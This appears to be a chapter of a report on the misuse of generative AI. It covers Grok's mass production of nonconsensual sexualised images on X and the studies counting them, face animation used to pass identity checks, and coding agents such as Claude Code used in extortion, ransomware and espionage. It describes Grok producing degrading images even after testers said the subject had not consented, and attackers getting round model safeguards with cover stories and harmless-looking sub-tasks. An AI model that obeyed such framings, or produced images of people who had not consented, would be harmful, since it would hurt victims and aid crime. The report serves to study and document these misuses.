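Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owns X. Users could already tag Grok's public account beneath a post on X and ask it to alter the picture. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, Grok was publishing undressed versions of photographs on request in May 2025, until press coverage led it to refuse.

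On 29 December 2025, X added an "edit image" option to the menu on photographs, which let any user alter a picture someone else had posted. Some artists said they would stop sharing their work on the site.

Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the explosion of interest to that post. Users then submitted photographs of women and children who, unlike Musk, had not chosen to have such pictures of themselves published. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

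*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post that Grok's account had made by 3 January, which mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Because the account belongs to a chatbot, it's unclear whether anybody at xAI wrote or approved the post. Musk's statement on 3 January was about users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

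The editing feature stayed open to everyone for several more days. In 24 hours of the account's output from that period, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported on 7 January.

On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited image generation through Grok on X to paying users. Like ElevenLabs' 2023 paywall, this did nothing to establish consent. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This restriction finally applied to the content, but it did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

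### How many images?

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool then labelled each one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. CCDH scaled both up to the full set:

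12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate. With 20,000 images drawn at random, the true share should lie within about 0.7 percentage points of 65%, or between 2.97 and 3.03 million images. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on just 101 pictures, each representing about 231 on X. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

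Labelling errors matter more, especially for the rare category of sexualised pictures of children. If the tool mistook just one in every 250 sexualised pictures of adults for a picture of a child, it would add about 50 false cases, half of the 101. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) mentions that CCDH also reviewed images by hand. This should have removed some mistakes, although people also find it hard to judge the ages of teenagers and young adults.

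The study defined "sexualised" broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition included sexual positions and sexual fluids but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so Musk's picture of himself would probably have qualified. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the three million include an unknown number of images of invented people and of users who edited their own photographs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* later overstated the finding by calling the three million images "explicit". But the count omits everything that users made in private.

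Two other analyses used different samples and definitions.

| Analysis | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed* | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | people in minimal attire | 53% |

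The Times journalists used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They called their figure of 1.8 million images conservative. Bouchaud, who worked for the European non-profit AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to describe each picture, and a manual check of 100 pictures supported its labels. Most of Bouchaud's images date from before the surge that followed Musk's post, so sexualised editing was already a large part of Grok's output when it was producing far fewer images.

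The analyses agree less well on children. Bouchaud reports that 2% of images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger, but that includes people in ordinary clothes. A manual search of this group found 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, against CCDH's 0.5%. Bouchaud's rate would give about 7,000 such pictures among all 4.62 million images, instead of 23,000. This suggests that the figure of 23,000 could be wrong by a factor of three, but it doesn't refute CCDH, because the dates and definitions differ and Bouchaud did not claim to have a representative sample.

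None of these counts shows how many pictures were made from photographs of real people without their consent. The closest evidence comes from a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin who read about 500 posts addressed to Grok. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of them asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small, but it suggests that invented characters and willing subjects do not account for most of the three million.

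### Posted beneath the original

On X, both the request to Grok and the result appeared in public, usually under somebody else's post. A man who uses a nudification site has to find and upload a photograph himself, and he can keep the result private, so his victim may never learn of it. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned Grok was not the author of the original post. These percentages cover every kind of request, including questions, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for images.

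The victim and her followers could therefore find the altered picture directly beneath the real one. Conger et al. quote a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself. Bouchaud describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted their own photographs and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as one showing them as a ballerina. Men then replied by asking for sexual and degrading edits of the same photographs, and Grok produced them.

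Public posting suited abusers who wanted to humiliate someone. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that requests often formed threads under a woman's picture, each more vulgar than the last, and it identified public degradation as a common motive in the wider nudification trade. According to The Guardian, users also coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to the results. Someone who had never heard of a nudification site could learn what the feature did and how to use it by reading the replies to an ordinary selfie.

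Removing the pictures was slow and incomplete. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported CCDH's finding that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible in posts on 15 January. Images from deleted posts also remained available to anyone with the direct link.

X had some evidence about consent that a nudification site lacks, because it knew which account had posted each photograph. It could have let only that account request edits, or asked the poster's permission first. This would have stopped strangers from using the feature in replies to the woman they were targeting, which is how much of the abuse took place. A determined abuser could still have saved the picture and reposted it himself. The restriction would also have blocked harmless edits to other people's pictures, such as jokes and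 restored colours.

### What later tests found

Outsiders could count the images that were posted publicly, but they have to run tests to study private use. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and claimed that the people pictured had not consented.

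The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results of the reporters' tests. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images for the same or nearly the same prompts.

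A developer can fairly argue that software cannot determine whether a stranger has consented, but xAI cannot use that defence here because the reporters stated in the prompt that the person had not consented.

The refusals by Gemini and ChatGPT are consistent with WIRED's December report, because the reporters asked outright, while the Reddit users had been looking for wording that would get past the safeguards. Stopping plain requests still seems to help. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* observes that tools with even basic safeguards have been "far less visibly abused at scale". However, abuse of ChatGPT is harder to see in any case, since it does not publish its pictures under the victim's post.

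Later checks suggest that X's limits reduced the public abuse but did not end it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found more than 15,000 posts in March that asked Grok to alter women's appearance, but Grok seemed to have stopped producing the pictures. In April the American campaign group NCOSE (2026) cited an NBC News investigation that had found dozens of recent sexual images and videos of real people on X, including some that Grok had edited to make women's clothing more revealing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that users could still get round the restrictions with creative prompts.

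In June WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised fakes of well-known women. IBTimes UK, which summarised the investigation, adds that researchers thought the new filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and that users of deepfake forums were complaining about them. Those complaints are decent evidence of a reduction, because the people making them wanted the feature to work. Pictures made on Grok's app and website are private by default, so how much undressing continues there in private is unknown.

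### Forged receipts and damage photographs

Instruction-based editing can also be used to defraud shops, employers and insurers. A customer can add a crack to a photograph of an intact plate and ask for a refund, an employee can raise the total on a restaurant receipt, and a driver can put a dent in an undamaged bumper. A builder might make much the same edits honestly, to show a client how a wall will look after repairs. The fraudulent picture is only evidence for a claim, so, unlike a nude image, it does little harm once somebody recognises it as false. A shop can compare a receipt with its own sales records or ask for the plate back, and an insurer can send someone to look at the car. But if an inspection costs $40, to use an invented figure, no shop will inspect a plate over a $25 refund. The effort of faking a convincing photograph used to help deter such claims. Automatic detection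 faces the difficulty that Cui's group met on 4chan, because nearly all of the photograph is genuine. Company accounts are a poor guide to how often this fraud happens, since a successful forgery looks like any other refund.

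## Face animation and impersonation on video

*Face animation* makes a still portrait move. A family can watch a great-grandmother blink and smile in an old photograph, and a company can turn a typed script into a training video with a synthetic presenter. Fraudsters have used the same feature to pass online face checks in other people's names, since these checks may require only a nod and a blink.

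### How a photograph borrows movement

The movement usually comes from a *driving video*, a recording of another person's face. In *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*, Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues (2020) published a method of this kind with its code, and named film production, photography and online retail as uses. Their software locates a small set of points on the face in the photograph and the matching points in every frame of the driving video. It learns to find points that describe movement well, without hand-labelled examples, by rebuilding one frame of a video from another using the movement around the points.

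To draw a new frame, the software works out where in the photograph each pixel should get its colour. Close to any one point,

place in photograph ≈ photograph's point + J × (pixel − driving video's point)

J is a two-by-two matrix that describes how the area around the point stretches or turns. Suppose a pixel lies four pixels below the driving video's point on the lower lip. If J leaves distances unchanged, the pixel's colour comes from four pixels below the matching point in the photograph. If that patch of skin is twice as tall in the driving video as in the photograph, J halves the vertical distance, and the colour comes from two pixels below. The software combines these local movements into a single movement for the whole picture. It also marks whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as teeth behind closed lips, and generates it, as inpainting does.

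Some earlier methods needed hours of labelled video of each person they animated. Once trained on many faces, Siarohin's model can animate a new one from a single photograph. Voice cloning also came to need less recorded material of each person, and in both cases this made it possible to impersonate more people.

Speech can replace the driving video. The model estimates lip and head movements from the sound, and with text-to-speech software the user only has to type a script. Microsoft's VASA-1, which the company withheld from release in 2024, works from one photograph and a speech recording.

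Face-swapping starts from footage of a performer and changes only the face. A *licensed avatar* is a synthetic presenter that speaks a script supplied by the customer. It is made from footage of an actor who agreed to the avatar, though not to every script. News reports tend to call all of these "deepfakes", so it is often impossible to tell what kind of product a criminal used.

The software processes the driving video one frame at a time, so a fast enough computer can use webcam frames to animate the face during a call. This has harmless uses, such as joining a meeting as the Mona Lisa for a joke. *Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020) adapts Siarohin's method to calls over weak connections, where one device can send the positions of ten points and the other can redraw the face from them.

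Real-time animation also made video calls less risky for fraudsters. St. Clair (2026) recalls in *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes* that scammers used to avoid such calls, which exposed them at once. Unlike a recording, a live fake can answer a question or turn its head on request. But a person still has to operate it throughout the call, so this kind of fraud takes more labor than fraud by automated text.

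### Deep Nostalgia, without speech

In February 2021 the genealogy company MyHeritage launched Deep Nostalgia, which animated faces in family photographs with technology licensed from D-ID. According to Gizmodo, the software detected which way the person was facing and picked a matching clip from a small collection of driving videos. Users could not choose the movements. Smithsonian Magazine, citing Newsweek, reported that users had animated ten million photographs by 4 March. They made nearly 100 million animations in the first year.

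MyHeritage had left speech out on purpose. At launch, the company said it wanted to prevent abuse "such as the creation of deepfake videos of living people", TechSpot reported. This was a basic misuse forecast. The company identified a harm, tied it to its own driving videos, and changed what the product could do.

The restriction applied to MyHeritage's product, not to D-ID's technology. In September 2021 D-ID demonstrated Speaking Portrait, which could make the person in any photograph appear to say whatever the user wanted, according to PetaPixel's *‘Speaking Portrait’ Turns Photos into Eerily Realistic Talking Heads* (2021). In *Speaking Portrait for LiveStory*, D-ID offers the technology to businesses for training programmes, online lessons and chatbots.

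MyHeritage added speech in March 2022, about a year after leaving it out. Genea-Musings (2022) carried the announcement of the feature, called LiveStory or DeepStory, in which an ancestor's portrait narrates a life story in a synthetic voice. In its guide to the feature, MyHeritage tells users not to animate living people without permission or enter false or offensive text. When users start from a family tree, the option appears only for relatives recorded as dead, but anyone can easily avoid this limit by uploading a new photograph and typing in a name. Videos by non-subscribers carry a MyHeritage logo, which subscribers on the top plan can remove. Users couldn't upload a recording of the person's real voice, though the company hoped to add that later.

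Leaving out speech did little to stop committed fraudsters, who could already use Siarohin's public code with a driving video of someone talking. It probably did more to prevent casual abuse, though nobody can count the videos that were never made. An app with tens of millions of users reaches many people who would fake a video of a classmate saying something if the app had a button for it, but who would never install research software. The protection lasted about a year, until MyHeritage wanted to sell talking portraits and replaced it with a much weaker one.

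### The Shanghai invoices

A month after Deep Nostalgia's launch, a case in Shanghai showed that a silent video of a moving face could be enough for serious fraud. Lan (2021), in *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, described how a criminal group registered shell companies through a government platform and used them to issue false tax invoices. The platform checked the face of each person registering. The group bought strangers' portraits and identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) a set and used an app to turn each portrait into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening their mouth. They then used an altered phone to send this video to the platform instead of live camera footage.

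The invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The unpaid tax would be only a fraction of that amount, because a false invoice lets a buyer claim an expense that never existed. Prosecutors named two defendants, Wu and Zhou, who had been in business since 2018, but it is unclear from the reports when they began to animate photographs.

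A suspect identified the tool as 活照片 ("Living Photo"), an app that animates photos. The group also needed stolen identity data, the altered phone and customers for the invoices. The suspects charged only 25 to 300 yuan to defeat a face check, and the manager of a security firm told Lan that employees were paying hackers 30 yuan a month to clock in for them on attendance apps.

Other groups sold the same service. In April 2021, police in Hefei arrested a gang that animated photographs so that buyers could register phone cards under false names. According to Xinhua's *一段段逼真的视频竟是伪造的* (2022), a suspect said the videos sold for 2 to 10 yuan each because they were so simple to make. By October 2021, prosecutors in the Shanghai district that handled the invoice case were saying that defeating face checks had become a new type of personal-data crime (Yuan, 2021).

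### The Arup call

In January 2024 a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. It invited him to a video call about confidential transactions. He had doubts, but the people on screen looked like the officer and several colleagues, and afterwards he sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Police found that everyone else on the call was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In May, Fortune (2024) identified Arup as the victim.

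According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024, the fraudsters had prepared the video conference in advance from public video and audio of the officer, and the employee had no real interaction with anybody on screen. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The police thus described a simpler method than the live fakery this case is often cited to prove. They did not name a tool or say whether the fraudsters animated photographs, swapped faces or altered the lips in real footage, so the case can't show that a developer failed to foresee this use of its product.

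The same answer describes a second call, in May 2024, that lasted nearly 30 minutes and cost another firm almost HK$4 million. Police believed the fraudster had again played altered footage. They advised people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to watch for flaws in the picture. This test would expose a recording straight away, but it would expose live animation only if the picture broke up.

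Fraudsters can also impersonate people on video with real footage. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme described in David (2026), *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam*. The attackers take over the account of someone the victim knows, invite the victim to a meeting and play webcam footage that they secretly recorded of earlier victims. They blame the lack of conversation on a sound fault and offer a "fix" that installs malware. According to the FBI, they stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. Since real footage works this well, face animation may make such calls only modestly more effective. Its main advantage is that it gives fraudsters a wider choice of people to impersonate. For example, they can impersonate a chief financial officer using his conference talks on YouTube, without first luring him onto a call.

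Stories about deepfakes have since included bigger losses than Arup's, and these need the same care. The Italian bank Fideuram lost €95 million to impersonators using AI, but *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) describes a fraud carried out by message and gives no evidence that a fake face was involved.

### Newsreaders for hire

In late 2022 two videos from an outlet called Wolf News circulated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In one, a newsreader accused the American government of hypocrisy over gun violence. The other praised cooperation between China and the United States. Analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, took the presenters for paid actors until they found the same two faces in unrelated advertisements, including one for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till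 You Make It* traces the faces to the catalogue of Synthesia, a London company, where they were called Jason and Anna.

Graphika was almost certain that the Wolf News videos were made with Synthesia's product, which makes them the best-documented link to a commercial product after the Shanghai app. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) noted that Synthesia advertised avatars based on "video footage of real actors". The company sold them for marketing and training videos, from $30 a month. No victim lost money, and no identified Wolf News video had more than 300 views. The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, which a better presenter would not have fixed. The avatars also offered little advantage over existing methods, since an unconnected campaign in Pakistan had already hired people to read scripts for fake news reports in 2021.

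Synthesia had foreseen this kind of misuse and written a rule against it, but did not enforce the rule well enough. Its website prohibited political content and promised that staff would screen every video before release. The Wolf News scripts were openly political, so a screener had a fair chance of recognising them as prohibited. Synthesia also confirmed that its technology had produced videos supporting the military in Burkina Faso, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*.

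### Live faces in romance scams and identity checks

A live fake face is more useful to a romance scammer than to someone impersonating an executive, because the romance victim expects to talk to the same person for weeks. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a Hong Kong ring that police broke up in October 2024. The scam began with texts from a woman who claimed to have the wrong number. Victims later saw her AI-generated face on video calls and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million. It is unclear how much of this depended on the calls, since similar scams had succeeded for years with text and stolen photographs.

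Official counts of such cases are tiny. Hong Kong police recorded three deepfake frauds in 2024, compared with 9,204 telephone deceptions, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*. But one deepfake case can involve a whole ring with many victims, and, as with cloned voices, the count omits fakes that nobody noticed. The FBI's figures for romance scams involving AI don't separate video from text or voice. The bureau did record about $13 million in losses in 2025 from online job interviews with faked voices or faces, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*.

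The evidence from identity checks is firmer, because a bank or certificate company keeps the images that applicants submit. Much of it concerns prepared pictures and not live video:

- In Hong Kong, police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of them successful. The group had merged their own faces with the photographs on stolen identity cards, according to iProov (2026), which sells identity checks.
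- In the Netherlands, a man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face, as Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reported from his trial. He had collected some of the identity documents by advertising a flat to rent. The security firm Brside reports that a court sentenced him in June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended.
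- In the Chinese city of Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos to defeat face checks, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports.

In the clearest live case, police in Spain arrested a man in August 2026 who had allegedly tried 38 times to pass as 30 different people in video identity checks. He wanted digital certificates, which allow the holder to sign documents with legal force. His face-changing software failed for a moment and revealed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). It's hard to know how typical he is, since fraudsters whose software never fails may not appear in police reports.

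Passing a facial recognition check doesn't guarantee much money. A man in Nanjing bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) reports that he took 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years.

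### When the harm falls on someone else's system

Several people warned of these misuses early. In December 2019 Deng Huijie, a cybersecurity professor at Singapore Management University, told a reporter that asking users to nod and blink was weak protection, because hackers could imitate those movements with software. His warning, in Xinhua's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019), closely matches the Shanghai method and came more than a year before Lan's report. The wider fears about video were less exact. In May 2018 IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* warned of fake videos of chief executives, but the concern was public statements, which journalists could try to debunk, rather than private calls to an employee.

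None of these warnings included an estimate of how often the misuse would happen. Deng said that photographs posted online had defeated face recognition for 70% of users in his trial. A bank could use that figure to judge how weak its defences might be, but not to predict how many people would attack them.

MyHeritage and Synthesia both recognized that their own products could be misused and acted to prevent it, though only MyHeritage's measure worked as intended while it lasted. MyHeritage expected a talking face to deceive a human viewer, but the fraud in Shanghai targeted a government computer system that didn't require sound. Deep Nostalgia's fixed clips may have hindered that kind of fraud more than its silence did, because users couldn't choose a particular sequence of nods and blinks. MyHeritage never presented the fixed clips as a safeguard, and letting users of a photo app choose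 the movements would have seemed like an ordinary improvement.

The developer of such an app would have trouble noticing this kind of fraud. A request to make a stranger's portrait nod looks the same as a request to animate a photo of a grandfather, and the harm occurs later, in a face check that the developer neither runs nor sees. To foresee this fraud, someone at the company would have had to ask who else relies on a moving face as evidence that a person is present. Deng had given the answer in his warning, but he was discussing the security of face checks, and a maker of photo apps had no particular reason to read it.

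The operator of the check has more power to prevent the fraud. Experts interviewed by Lan wanted phone makers to stop criminals from replacing the camera picture, a defence that works regardless of which app made the video. In June 2026, India's home ministry warned that fraudsters were recording faces on deceptive video calls and using them to pass banks' checks (IANS, *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems*, 2026). It likewise urged financial firms to strengthen those checks at once (The New Indian Express, *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, 2026).

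When the repair is left to banks, the developer learns nothing from it. A bank that catches a false face can close the account without knowing what software produced the face. Except in the Shanghai invoice case, the reports on these face-check frauds don't name the product used to make the fake, so its developer may never have heard of the crime.

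## Coding assistants and cybercrime

A coding assistant writes, explains and repairs software. Early versions finished a line or a short function that a programmer had begun. Current ones can work through a whole job, such as moving a shop's records to a new database. Criminals and spies have used coding assistants to break into computers, steal data and write *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

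### From finishing a function to finishing a job

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code. A programmer described what a function should do, and Codex wrote it:

code = model(description, code so far)

Codex did well on problems at about the level of easy interview questions. The programmer still had to run the code, read any error messages and decide what to do next.

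An *agent* does those things as well. Software around the model passes it a goal, and the model answers with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, which helps determine the next one:

next action = model(goal, earlier actions and their results)

The cycle repeats until the job is done. Anthropic's Claude Code works this way.

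Seeing the results of each step helps a model a great deal in long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it can't correct mistakes, it will finish 0.9²⁰ of such jobs, or about 12%. If it can notice each failure and try once more, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it will finish 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. These numbers are invented, and a real model often repeats its mistakes, but letting the same model check its work and retry could make it far more useful to an honest programmer or a thief.

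### Ordinary steps on other people's machines

*Penetration testers* are specialists whom companies hire to break into their own networks. Their requests to a coding assistant may read just like a criminal's. Both may use the same tools and copy the same database, and many of the steps are also part of routine computer maintenance.

An intrusion can be harder for a filter to catch than a nude picture of a real person, because it may look harmless until somebody sees the whole operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who divided their work into tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and told the model that they worked for genuine security firms.

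Sometimes even the finished work is harmless. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and their employers accepted the results. The harm came from the deception and from the wages, which help fund North Korea's weapons programmes, so inspecting the code could not have revealed it.

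An attacker can make money from the same break-in through both extortion and rewards for reporting the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker was also extorting.

Since developers can learn so little from the request, they might check the customer's identity instead. But attackers often use stolen *API keys*, codes that let a program use somebody's paid account. One political hacker in Anthropic's 2026 report used only stolen keys for a month, so an identity check would have led to innocent customers. Developers could also require proof that the user controls the target machine, but that would inconvenience honest testers, and an intruder who already has the administrator's password might pass.

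### What OpenAI's researchers expected

Chen and colleagues tested Codex for criminal uses and concluded that it did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". It was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could supply parts of them. It easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, which ransomware does but a backup program may also need to do. It was worse at finding security flaws than even simple *static analysis* tools, which check code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. The researchers also consulted threat analysts and watched online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for automated coding but no mention of using language models to write malware.

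They named two future dangers. One was *polymorphic malware*, which keeps rewriting its own code while doing the same thing, so that antivirus software can't recognise it from earlier samples. The other was that models would find flaws in a program's logic, such as a page that fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see it. Simple scanners are bad at finding these flaws because the code contains no obvious error, but the group expected sufficiently capable models to excel at it.

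A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the method OpenAI had used to judge such risks. A *hazard analysis* lists what could go wrong with a system and rates each hazard by severity and probability. Khlaaf and colleagues rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rated the use of Codex to build weapons systems 1E, because the model could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. They rated Codex's tendency to add bugs to code that already had some 2B, which is unacceptable on their scale.

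OpenAI's few worked examples don't include deliberate computer crime. The main security hazard in its summary is that a coding assistant could accidentally suggest vulnerable or malicious code to an honest programmer. But the published list is incomplete, so OpenAI may have rated hacking elsewhere.

Neither group said how many years away serious misuse was. Khlaaf and colleagues' long-term measures included building detectors for malicious requests and filtering the training data to remove code that helps attackers. They called these measures long-term because the work was difficult, and warned that the order of their measures did not reflect how serious the risks were.

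Their immediate advice was to limit how many requests a user could make, learn what normal usage looked like so that unusual volumes would stand out, and keep testing the model as it improved. Chen and colleagues also recommended limits and monitoring, but warned that these might not keep pace with more capable models.

### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

By the summer of 2025 a criminal was using Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic reported that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and social security numbers. Demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and some direct demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic gave no figure for ransom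 payments.

The agent worked inside the victims' networks while the criminal directed it. It also analysed the stolen accounts to suggest how much each victim could afford, and drafted ransom notes to match. Carlini's group had expected language models to make this kind of tailoring cheap. The criminal's standing instructions included a cover story about authorised security tests.

Anthropic appears to have found the operation through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts go looking for abuse. It then banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. Anthropic also found a Chinese group through ad hoc hunting. According to the same report, the group had used Claude for nine months against targets including Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

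The second crime was closer to what Chen's group had tested for. From at least January 2025, a person in Britain sold ransomware packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write the encryption or the more difficult Windows code without Claude. The advertisements said the products were for education and research. Anthropic named no victims, so the case is evidence that an unskilled person could make and market ransomware, but not that the ransomware did much damage.

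### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

It estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The estimate is based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, and it depends on how the work is counted. In one example, the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results of 1 to 4 hours of automated work, or 3 or 4% of the total time.

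The agent's output contained many false successes, such as passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Unlike a criminal with thousands of possible victims, a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry cannot switch to another target after a failure.

The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it, but only after the campaign had begun. Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

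### Wider use in 2026

In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (June 2026) reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The hacker was still inexperienced and left gaping holes in the work.

Skilled people could also do more alone. Anthropic described a French-speaking political hacker who targeted 42 organisations that spring, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. In one theft, the hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then used Claude to build a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to a political movement. Another group targeted about 50 organisations around the world, and two of its members were undergraduates at a Chinese university.

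The largest thefts in Anthropic's report involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software company and obtained data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) described another theft, from four Ukrainian organisations.

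Google's findings show a similar trend. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first active operations using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while running. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, still emphasised that AI was making attackers more productive. By September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google's investigators had traced the theft of thousands of login credentials to a set of agents built around a coding chatbot, which took them in under six hours.

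The most automated case came two months later. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reported that Google had found an attacker's server where AI agents used newly announced software patches to write attacks and launched them without human help. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server held stolen data.

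Attackers still make the decisions that matter most to them. Anthropic notes that they choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money. In several of Anthropic's most serious cases, a person directed every step, so the degree of automation doesn't reliably indicate how much harm an operation does.

### How much is the company's word

Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell AI models and see the abuse in their own logs. Anthropic's reports seldom name victims, and outsiders cannot read the conversations behind the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic also benefits if readers believe its products are powerful and its investigators are effective.

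Some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Google's November findings came from an attacker's exposed server, and its September case came from investigators examining a break-in. In July 2026, Microsoft separately described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic's reports also include web addresses and other traces that security firms can compare with their own records.

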